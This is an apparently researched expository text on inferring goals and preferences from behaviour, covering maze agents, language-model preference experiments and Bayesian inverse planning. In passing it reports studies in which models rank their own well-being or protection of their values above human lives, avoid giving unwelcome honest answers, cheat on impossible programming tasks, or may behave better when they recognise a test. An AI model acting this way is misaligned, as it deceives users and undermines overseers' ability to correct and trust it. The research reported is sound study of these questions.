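Many programs go through several stages of training with different goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how these stages combine. Its agents moved through random 64-square mazes that each contained one object. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The objects came in 12 combinations of three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

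Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave them 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For the test, they added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects, and put two objects in each maze. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

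These agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. Elo is a form of the Boltzmann rule in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the purchasing agent's odds of 9 to 1 in favour of supplier A would be a lead of 382 points. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the rest.

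That figure is an average over a wider set of about 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It leaves out near-ties, which are the hardest pairs to predict. Even so, it means that a single ranking describes most of what each agent chose. Brown and Young then looked for the source of these rankings in the agents' training:

- Shape usually counted for more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But the pattern depended on the shape, since an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared little for diamonds.
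- Preferences from the first stage survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds.
- A feature that appeared in both stages grew stronger and blocked new preferences. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

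### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's explanation is a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape in the test, and simulates how training would change them. It has five steps:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else.
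2. Calculate the object's value to the agent as v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of hidden numbers, and S is a table of how fast agents learn about each feature and how far learning about one affects another.
3. Turn values into choices with the Boltzmann rule, counting "reach nothing" as an option worth 0. If the maze holds one object, the agent reaches it with probability p = exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)).
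4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome. Start the second stage from the w that the first one produced.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. This involves 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent.

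The entropy term keeps p below 1. The slope in step 4 contains the factor 1 − τv, so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final v of 1.43 and a 0.81 probability of reaching the goal.

A simplified calculation with the fitted numbers shows how this produces the patterns in the agents' preferences. Suppose every feature starts at 0 and learning about one has no effect on the others. Each increase in the goal's value then splits among its features in proportion to their learning strengths, which are 8.88 for cross, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamond. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 1.43 × 8.88/(8.88 + 4.52) = 0.95 and leaves 0.48 for "red".

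| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent values the red cross at 0.81 because it is red. Training on the red cross can then add only 0.63 more, and a third of that goes to "red", so "cross" ends up at 0.41. "Diamond" keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. "Cross" ends up worth more than twice as much if the agent trains on the red cross first.

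If two of these agents can choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the one trained only on the red cross should choose the blue cross in 61 per cent of the trials where it reaches either object. The one trained on the red diamond first should choose the red ring in 65 per cent of such trials, although its latest training was the same as the other agent's.

The full method correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 87.71 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They had fitted the method to the same agents, but it was almost as accurate on held-out training histories. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28 per cent on the first measure, so earlier training matters.

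The evidence that simulating the sequence of training improves the method is weaker. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 87.10 per cent, almost as high as the full method. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but fairly small effect, which their model may not fully capture. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, so it can't represent an agent that likes red crosses but neither red things nor crosses in general. Brown and Young tested only one kind of network, trained in one kind of maze.

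### Agents that differ only by chance

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much a preference depends on luck. An earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that luck can matter a great deal. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes usually showed the opposite preference.

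*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. In one test, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's initial settings and the mazes it trains on. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose it, while others still chose the gem.

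Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of the difference between the two groups to how screens produce yellow, although an observer might conclude that the first group preferred shape and the second preferred colour. Screens make yellow by combining red and green light, so the network, which receives red, green and blue as separate channels, can find a yellow line using either red or green alone. An agent that relies on the green channel tends to choose green lines, whatever it has learned about shape. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Some agents didn't fit this explanation. One preferred green lines, then red lines, then yellow gems, so it may also have learned something about shape.

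Brown and Young's main patterns are averages over many agents, so they are less likely to be due to chance than the preferences of any one agent. An observer who studies a single program can't average over agents in this way. She may also describe the program's preference in terms of the wrong feature, and her forecasts will then fail when the colours change.

### Whether a learned pull is a value

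The agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross would pass many domain-change tests for a preference for red, because it chooses consistently and pursues red things even when the maze or the shape is new. But Brown and Young never rewarded it for reaching red things in general. It acquired the preference because both goals happened to be red and the network learns about red fairly easily. Its success in new mazes is good evidence of what it pursues, but not of what anyone intended it to pursue. A purchasing program could learn to follow the green leaf in the same way.

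Such a pull may still be a value even if nobody intended it, since people also have values that nobody intended them to have. One reason to call it a value is that the agent changes its means when circumstances change. The walls differ in every maze, so an agent that regularly reaches red objects can't be repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues make this argument precise by calculating how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some reward and for a *device* that follows a fixed rule in each situation. In a small simulated grid, one policy went to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation gives clear answers because it considers only rewards for reaching a particular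 square. If it allowed every possible reward, Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation would fit the memorised route perfectly.

Some evidence also comes from inside a network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco's agents, which had learned to find cheese near the top right corner, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found 11 channels in the network that track the position of the cheese. They could often send the agent to a spot of their choosing by changing one of 32,768 numbers inside the network. Something in this network therefore represents a destination, and the agent's route depends on it.

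But the same agent also behaved as if it were responding to a cue. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close. Straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. An agent weighing cheese against effort would care about the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls.

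CoinRun provides another reason not to call the agent's behaviour a value. Langosco's agents have an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how many points are still to come and guides the actor's training. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept running past that point. If a value has to come from how the agent evaluates an outcome, this behaviour doesn't qualify. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has goals, because every behavioural test assumes some definition of a goal.

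That conclusion seems too strong, because outcome devaluation can help test whether a behaviour reflects a value or a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two versions for artificial agents. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Brown and Young's agents can't understand an announcement, but a researcher could place one right next to red objects that now lose it points, let it learn to avoid them, and then return it to the full maze. If it still crossed the maze towards red objects, its approach would look like a habit. If it avoided them as soon as it returned, that would support calling its original approach a value, although the extra training might only have taught it to turn away from red. According to the same paper, behaviour in such simple tasks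 reveals little by itself, so the researcher would also have to intervene inside the network, as Mini and colleagues did.

Until someone runs such a test, "standing preference" is the safer description of what Brown and Young found.

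## Tests on language models across tasks and contexts

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks as an assistant. Brown and Young knew exactly which objects had earned their maze agents points, but nobody can make such a list for a language model, because its training combines a huge amount of text with many kinds of reward. However, an observer can describe almost any two options to the model in words and ask it to choose.

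Much of the recent research builds on *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, drawn from a set of about 500. Each model's choices fitted a single ranking fairly well, and the fit was better for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems of their own, and that these include some unwelcome values, such as ranking their own well-being above that of humans. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, reports that models' choices remained coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages, reworded or preceded by unrelated text.

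These were *stated* preferences, because the models only said which outcome they preferred and their answers had no consequences. *Revealed* preferences come from choices that have consequences for the chooser. Either kind can be consistent without coming from a value, as with the agent that ordered from the alphabetically first supplier.

### Fitting scores to paired choices

Mazeika and colleagues used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. Each time the chooser considers an outcome, its momentary utility varies around μ following a normal distribution, and the chooser takes whichever outcome is ahead at that moment. This gives

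P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the averages are equal, the chooser takes A half the time. If A leads by as much as the combined spread in the denominator, it takes A 84 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann rule comes from the same account with Gumbel shocks in place of normal ones.

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. The purchasing agent that read only the top of the list had a similar bias. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, correct for it by adding one number to the Boltzmann rule for two options:

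P(first option) = exp(b₁ − b₂ + a) / (1 + exp(b₁ − b₂ + a)).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the scores of the options shown first and second, and a is the *position bias*, which is positive if the model favours the first. Wang and colleagues report all these numbers in Elo points, where 400 points again mean odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose a model prefers task X to task Y by 100 points and favours whichever option comes first by 400. When X comes first, it leads by 500 points and the model chooses it 95 per cent of the time. When X comes second, it trails by 300 points and the model chooses it 15 per cent of the time. An observer who averaged these two rates would get 55 per cent and infer a lead of only 34 points. The formula recovers the correct lead of 100 points by taking half the sum of 500 and −300.

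Wang and colleagues measured the position bias of 20 models in two experiments, one with questions and one with tasks from people's jobs. The table gives five of them, in Elo points:

| Model | Bias with questions | Bias with job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 483 towards the first | 964 towards the first |
| DeepSeek V3 | 374 towards the second | 5 towards the first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 263 towards the second | 639 towards the second |
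| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 284 towards the second | 196 towards the first |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 towards the second | 16 towards the first |

Llama 3.3's bias of 964 points towards the first option means odds of 257 to 1. If the model preferred one job task to another by 300 points, it would still choose the preferred task only about 2 per cent of the time when that task was listed second, so the estimate of its preference depends on a few rare choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias changed direction between the experiments, so researchers cannot measure position bias once and subtract it everywhere. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in both experiments, compared with 230 and 417 for the others.

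The correction also assumes that a model's bias toward a position is equally strong whatever the options are. A model that used position only to choose between options it favoured almost equally would not fit this assumption.

### Models that must do the task they choose

Wang and colleagues made their 20 models, from ten providers, name a task on the first line of the answer and then do it, so they describe the results as revealed preferences. People in an economics experiment have a reason to choose honestly because they receive the prize they pick. A language model's only stake is the task itself, so this design gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares which task it does.

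In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with exactly twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 150 choices for each kind of task. Wang and colleagues estimated how often each model chose the shorter version at each output length, and compared the averages for tedious and creative tasks.

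If a model's only preference were to write less, it would choose the shorter version equally often whether or not the task was tedious. Most models chose it more often when the task was tedious, so length alone does not explain their choices. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason first and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that never do.

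Wang and colleagues call this *tedium aversion*, but a model that had learned in training to avoid errors would make the same choices. All three tedious tasks, but none of the creative ones, have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. Every extra Roman numeral is another chance to make a mistake. Tedium and checkable answers always occurred together, as the certificate and the few clicks did in the coffee orders. Testing a tedious task with no right answer would help to separate them.

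The second experiment used 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. Wang and colleagues created the leisure questions by letting models write about any topic, then having a language model invent questions that would elicit similar texts. Each of the 20 models then made 900 choices between questions from different categories and answered the ones it picked.

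Leisure questions scored highest with nearly every model, often by hundreds of points, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored low with all 20 models. The highest and lowest categories were typically more than 600 points apart, which means a model would choose the higher one 97 per cent of the time.

The preference for leisure questions is consistent, but a habit could explain it just as well as a value. Of 400 essays the models wrote on subjects of their own choice, 84 per cent were contemplative pieces on themes such as memory and attention. An agent strongly disposed to write such essays would pick questions that call for them, whether or not it values the result. Also, a language model wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote all the others.

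Wang and colleagues then looked for features that made a question more or less attractive to models, with other features held constant. Models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome (by 310 points, or odds of about 6 to 1). Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving bad news instead of flattering the user. Models also avoided obscene questions (by 463 points) and favoured questions where an answer could be very helpful (by 204). But the models themselves judged which questions had these features, and they often disagreed. Scores based on each model's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with scores based on the majority's labels.

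For the third experiment, Wang and colleagues took 180 tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments, with 20 from each of nine economic sectors. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and tended to avoid real estate, retail and finance. The researchers cut off the output after 300 tokens to save money, so the models only began the tasks, but they had no information about this limit when they chose.

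The models agreed with one another more about questions than about jobs. The rank correlation between a typical pair of models (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones) was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for sectors. It was lower for individual items, at 0.63 for questions and 0.46 for job tasks. Some pairs of models showed no agreement about sectors.

This kind of agreement shows that the preferences are not random, but it is weak evidence that they are values, because models that learn from similar text could just as easily share habits. The experiments also did not test whether one model's choices among questions predict its choices among jobs. However, Wang and colleagues mention a mismatch between the two. Models favoured technical jobs, but among the questions they preferred explaining concepts to tasks closer to coding.

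More capable models had more consistent preferences about questions, with fewer cycles in which they chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and it weakened to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues left out models with a position bias of 200 points or more. For job tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from weaker position bias.

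Other researchers have found less coherent preferences. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck put models in a game where earning the most points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in the game lacked a unified set of preferences. Wang and colleagues report that Yamin and colleagues compared stated with revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence. Wang and colleagues also note that the game was artificial, unlike the realistic tasks in their own experiments. That may explain part of the difference. But a trade-off also requires more of an agent than a ranking does, because the agent has to weigh how much of one thing it would give up for another. A model could rank tasks consistently without being able to do this.

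### The same choice in five contexts

A model that chooses consistently when asked a question on its own may choose differently when the question comes up during another task. Trhlik and colleagues tested this with five models and more than 1.2 million choices. They told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, and had it reason briefly within that task before choosing. A neutral version contained only the question.

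In some tests, models chose between two of 15 countries, for instance by saying which had better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared the winners in every pair of contexts, for each model and each of six traits. They found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons, with 40 per cent for subjective traits and 31 per cent for the two with a factual answer.

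To see how much of this might come from incidental changes, they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded questions and with different sampling temperatures. On that model, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 per cent), rewording in 3 of 30 (10 per cent) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5 per cent). About 5 per cent of comparisons would look significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect.

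Trhlik and colleagues also say that context matters more than the order of the options, but the country experiment supports this less directly. They showed every pair in both orders and, for these comparisons, kept only the roughly 80 per cent of choices that were the same in both. About one choice in five therefore changed with the order, through position bias or chance. Removing those choices keeps them from distorting the comparison between contexts, but it does not make position bias small.

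The other choices concerned 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money, or an AI avoiding shutdown. The invented numbers below show how a model can be perfectly consistent in each context and still change between them:

| Outcome | Utility when writing a school essay | Utility when writing a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| One life saved | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 dogs saved | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| $1 million received | 1.0 | 1.6 |

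Neither column contains a cycle, and a life comes first in both. But the dogs and the money change places, and a life is worth 3 times as much as the money in one column and 1.5 times as much in the other. The model has a definite preference between the dogs and the money in each context, but the two preferences are opposite. An observer who pooled the two sets of choices would see the model switch between the two and might conclude that it was almost indifferent.

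The overall rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. These figures are compatible because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so their broad order is very stable. Even if all 50 outcomes moved four places, the correlation would still be about 0.96.

Changes were largest for animals, human lives and the model's own survival. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions, stopping someone from altering the AI's values ranked above preventing one death there. The same was true for two regions in the video diary and for none in the other contexts, so using only the neutral question would have missed this.

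The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This somewhat overstates the effect of context, because the highest and lowest of five imperfect estimates would differ even if context had no effect. Ratios also become unstable when one outcome is worth almost nothing, which may explain some of the much larger shifts at the extremes.

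A model can have values and still choose differently in different contexts. When it writes a video diary, for example, it may be choosing what would suit the person who will read the script aloud. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes what a model prefers or what it thinks the user expects. A habit could also produce the same results if the words "Reddit post" have become a cue for a certain kind of answer. Their experiment therefore limits how widely an observer can apply a measured preference, but it can't show where the preference came from.

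### Advice, refusals and effort

If a model values an outcome, that should affect more than its answers to questions about preference. Slama and colleagues asked five models from two providers to compare 72 possible donation recipients and to rank half of them directly. The results of the two methods were closely correlated (0.91 to 0.92). The models could also sort the same names alphabetically when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so they were not just ranking the names alphabetically.

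Slama and colleagues then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations, without telling them to act on their preferences:

| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to give to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among the entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
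| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one slightly less, two no different |
| Web research and computer security tasks to win money for an entity | No significant difference in any model |

Donation advice followed preferences very closely, but the change of domain was small. "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I give to?" contain the same two names, so any fixed response to the names would produce matching answers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

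The refusals are somewhat better evidence, since declining to answer is a different action from naming a favourite. They also show that a user's experience can depend on a preference she doesn't know about. But the less preferred entities may also be more controversial, which could explain both the ranking and the refusals.

Accuracy on the reading questions hardly varied with the models' preferences. In the model with the clearest effect, it rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. An effect this small could have gone undetected in the more complex tasks, because Slama and colleagues ran them with only ten entities per model. They suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh a model's preferences, or that the preferences are learned associations with little influence on behaviour.

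Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the work, explains why they needed unusual tasks. Telling models to do their best did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because they were already trying as hard as they could. The same instruction did improve their persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

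Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices. Each model then entered an imaginary writing competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the texts without knowing which version each came from.

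They also made three comparisons that did not depend on a model's own ranking:

| Difference between the two versions | Comparisons won by the version named first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "You are a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

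The 95 per cent confidence interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average benefit was probably below 4 percentage points. The appeal for effort added nearly 27 percentage points. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with nothing at stake.

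This test comes closer than the other behavioural tests to separating a value from a fixed response. As in outcome devaluation, the task stays the same and only the worth of its outcome changes. An agent that values the outcome has a reason to adjust its effort, but one that merely tends to name one outcome when shown two does not. The finding is therefore evidence against reading the rankings as values that guide behaviour in general.

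One commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that a model can probably tell that the competition is fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same competition did affect quality, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, because training may have made models respond to any mention of a biological weapon, real or fictional, whereas winning money for pandas matters only if the prize exists. Another commenter cited a study in which models' reports of motivation matched their choices. The reply was that those preferences were about tasks, where saying "I like this" may partly be a prediction that the model will do the task well.

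Even an agent with real values might show no difference. A conscientious translator does not give a client worse work because she dislikes the charity that will receive the fee. If training has given a model a similar commitment to good work, its preferences among outcomes would have little effect on the quality of its work. The models' response to the appeal for effort shows that they could write better, but it doesn't show that they wanted to win, because models have also learned to follow instructions.

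### A signal inside one model

Researchers can also look for a signal inside a model that tracks how strongly it prefers a task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a search for such a signal in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Gemma was given pairs of tasks from a set of 10,000, and it chose one task from each pair and began it. A Thurstone model then converted the choices into a score for each task. The scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between repeated runs.

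The next step was to record the network's internal numbers as it read each task by itself and fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the task's score. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.86.

A probe could predict Gemma's choices by detecting a task's subject rather than Gemma's evaluation of the task. If Gemma usually chooses mathematics, for example, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices. The study therefore trained the probe on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the one left out, where the correlation was still 0.82. A probe that used only a numerical summary of the task's text reached 0.35. One trained on Gemma before its training as an assistant reached 0.63, so some of the signal was there before that training.

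Testing the probe on a held-out topic shows that it detects something general. But Gemma's preferences on that topic were measured with the same kind of paired choice as on the training topics, so the test gives little evidence about whether its preferences affect other behaviour.

In a further experiment, the researcher changed Gemma's preferences by telling it that it hated cheese, or loved cats, and measured its choices again. Changes in the probe's output had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often Gemma chose tasks on those subjects. A probe that only detected whether a task was about cheese would have given the same output before and after. The speed of the change is also evidence against a habit like the one in the repetition model, which weakens only as the agent takes other actions.

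These instructions changed Gemma's preferences so much that the new scores correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. The probe may therefore detect an evaluation that belongs to whatever character Gemma is playing, which would make it a poor candidate for a standing preference. The probe worked fairly well when Gemma played a practical man from the American Midwest or a devoted lover of beauty (0.74 and 0.73). It failed for a sadist, whose preferences were the reverse of Gemma's usual ones (−0.16).

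A probe may also detect a signal that has no effect on choices. To check this, the researcher added the probe's pattern to Gemma's internal numbers while it read one task and subtracted the pattern while it read the other. This changed the chance of choosing the first task by about 17 per cent, while random patterns had no effect on average. The result is some evidence that the signal helps cause Gemma's choices, but it is weak because the experiment used only pairs on which those choices already varied.

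### Training in health alone

Asking a model to choose can reveal its current dispositions, but changing its training gives researchers more control over where those dispositions come from. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment at OpenAI. The researchers used a language model to write realistic conversations that tested for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks, then rewarded the model they were training for answers that showed these traits.

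In the most informative version, all these conversations were about health. They made up 5 per cent of the training, and the other 95 per cent was identical to that of a comparison model trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then tested both models outside health. The model with the health training did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, significantly so on 14, and did significantly worse on one. Its average improvement over all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

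A habit tied to medical cues would not have changed how the model wrote programs, so this result rules out the narrowest kind of habit. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested the other direction by training a model on conversations from many domains, but not health or science, and its answers about health improved.

Their other controls used models trained on conversations from all the domains, so they apply to the health-only model just by analogy:

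- The conversations alone did not produce the improvement. When the researchers kept them but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten evaluations improved significantly. With the original rewards, seven did.
- More frequent refusals did not explain it. The trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model. But where neither refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.
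- Recognising a test remains a possible explanation. On evaluations drawn from real users' conversations, the trained model did better on 14 of 16, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations.

We would expect the smaller gain on real conversations if the model behaved especially well when it noticed a test, but those evaluations may also differ in other ways.

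The new behaviour was also fairly persistent. When the researchers told the comparison model to play a bad medical adviser, its average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained in all the domains fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to play a careful adviser. The second model's resistance to playing a bad adviser fits a standing preference better than Gemma's attitude to cheese does.

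Similar behaviour across tasks still doesn't settle whether the model has a value. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a medical conversation and a programming test can both call for honesty, and they regard such common features as part of their hypothesis. Training could have taught the model to care about the people its answers affect. It could also have strengthened general habits, such as admitting uncertainty and adding warnings, which graders reward in almost any domain. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a warning would do harm. If a warning would frighten a patient out of taking a medicine she needs, a model that cares about her should leave it out, while a model that warns from habit should include it.

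## Exact inference compared with readers learned from data

Suppose a model warns patients, and an observer wants to know whether it does so because it cares about them or from habit. She can write down both explanations and calculate how well each predicts the model's answers. This is *exact inference*, which computes the probability of each candidate set of values from an explicit model of how the agent chooses. She could also use a *learned reader*, a model trained on many examples of behaviour to output an agent's preferences directly. A learned reader is quick to use once trained and can handle behaviour that nobody knows how to model by hand. Neither method can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

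### Inverse planning step by step

The usual form of exact inference for agents that plan is *Bayesian inverse planning*. It treats behaviour as the output of a planner and works backwards to the goals and beliefs that the planner started from:

1. List every candidate combination of goal and belief, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each combination, solve the agent's planning problem to find how probable each action would be.
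3. Multiply the prior by the probabilities of all the actions the agent took.
4. Divide each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Beliefs can change during an episode, so Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, include a term for how the agent updates them. In words, the posterior for a goal and a belief is proportional to

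prior × product over steps of [P(action | goal, current belief) × P(current belief | previous belief, current state)].

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) calculates action probabilities with a Boltzmann rule, which makes an action less probable as the cost of the best plan that starts with it rises.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use a three-restaurant task that shows what the method can do. In a simplified version, a woman stands outside a Chinese and a Mexican restaurant, both open. A Japanese restaurant is out of sight around the corner. She walks to the corner, sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food.

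There are six ways to rank three restaurants, and the woman may have believed that the Japanese one was open or closed, so the observer has to work out her best plan for each of 12 combinations. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, and the probability that she believed it was open is 0.95. At each of her two decisions, she takes the best action with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If she ranks Japanese first and Chinese second, and believed the Japanese restaurant was open, her behaviour has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she ranks Chinese first, walking to the corner was a mistake, and the probability is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

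The last column of the table shows what the observer should conclude if the Japanese restaurant turned out to be open and the woman still went back for Chinese food:

| Ranking | Posterior if the Japanese restaurant is closed | Posterior if it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Chinese, Mexican | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Japanese, Mexican, Chinese | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Chinese first (two rankings) | 0.09 | 0.50 |
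| Mexican first (two rankings) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

She eats the same meal in both cases, so an observer who only counted meals would draw the same conclusion from both. Inverse planning infers a clear preference for Japanese food in the first case. In the second, it leaves four rankings about equally probable, because each requires assuming that she made one mistake.

The method compares only the candidates on the list, so an observer who lists only rankings will always conclude that the woman has one. If the observer had also listed "she picks at random", with the same prior as each ranking, that explanation would have had a posterior of 0.38 in the second case, well above that of any single ranking.

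### How the number of plans grows

If all three restaurants were out of sight, the woman could hold any of eight combinations of beliefs about which were open, and the observer would need 6 × 8 = 48 plans. For m restaurants the number is m! × 2^m, which is 46,080 for six and 3.7 billion for ten. If the observer were also uncertain about the planner, allowing for five levels of noise and for the woman to act either from habit or from a plan would make these figures ten times as large.

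Observers can often save work by using the structure of the problem. For example, if someone only wants the best restaurant that is open, every ranking with the same first choice leads to the same plan as long as that restaurant is open, so the observer needs to compute that plan only once. Researchers also limit the number of candidate goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers a person's intentions from their demonstration of a task to a robot, reports that Bayesian methods typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones.

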